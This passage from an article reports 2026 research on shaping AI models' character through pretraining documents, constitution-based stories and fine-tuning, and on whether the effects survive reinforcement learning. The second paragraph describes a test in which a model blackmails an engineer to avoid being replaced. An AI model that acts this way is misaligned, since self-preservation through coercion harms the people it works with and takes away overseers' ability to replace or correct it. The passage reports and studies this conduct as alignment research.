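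On tests less like those questions, the benefit disappeared. On chat tests, the copy trained on good examples scored about the same as the one trained on bad examples, and on one test it scored lower. Both did as well as or better than the copy trained on neither, which suggests that reading about alignment at all may have mattered more than how the AI in the documents behaved. On agent tasks such as impossible coding problems, the three copies did not differ significantly on average, and reinforcement learning improved all three on most chat tests. Given the rich-get-richer result, we would not expect this pattern if the documents had given a good character a real lead and task rewards had not depended on character. Either the documents never gave that character much of a lead outside fictional scenarios, or reinforcement learning changes the characters themselves and not just the balance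 between them.

*Teaching Claude Why* (Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues, 2026) reports more lasting success at Anthropic. The researchers used documents about the constitution, Anthropic's description of the character it wants Claude to have, and stories about AIs acting in line with it. In a test where a model can blackmail an engineer to avoid being replaced, training on a large set of these documents and stories reduced the blackmail rate from 65% to 19%, though none of the stories was specifically about blackmail. In separate runs with a smaller Claude model, the improvements from constitution documents persisted through reinforcement learning. But those runs rewarded harmlessness, which favours a well-behaved character anyway. They show that early documents and later safety training can reinforce each other, but they don't show whether the improvements would survive training that rewarded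 only task success.

Another of their experiments may help explain why training on good behaviour can fail to settle a model's character. They fine-tuned Claude Sonnet 4 on about 10,000 examples of an assistant turning down temptations much like those in the tests. Misaligned behaviour fell only from 22% to 15%. When the responses also explained the values behind the decision, it fell to about 3%. An assistant might not take up a temptation for many reasons, including not having noticed it, and an explanation rules some of them out. Training on 3 million tokens of conversations in which the assistant advised users on their own ethical dilemmas worked as well as training on 85 million tokens of examples closer to the tests.

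Li, Wichers and colleagues (2026) show the dependence on earlier training more directly in *Model Spec Midtraining*. They trained models on synthetic documents about different specifications of how a model should behave, then fine-tuned all the models identically. The models ended up with different values depending on which specification their documents had described.

Geodesic, where several of Tice's team work, now regards alignment pretraining as only a partial solution for models that undergo commercial post-training, and notes that the benefits have degraded in replications. It is therefore adding early character training to larger open models, mostly Nemotron 3 Super, and then applying reinforcement learning on agent tasks to find out how much of the character remains.
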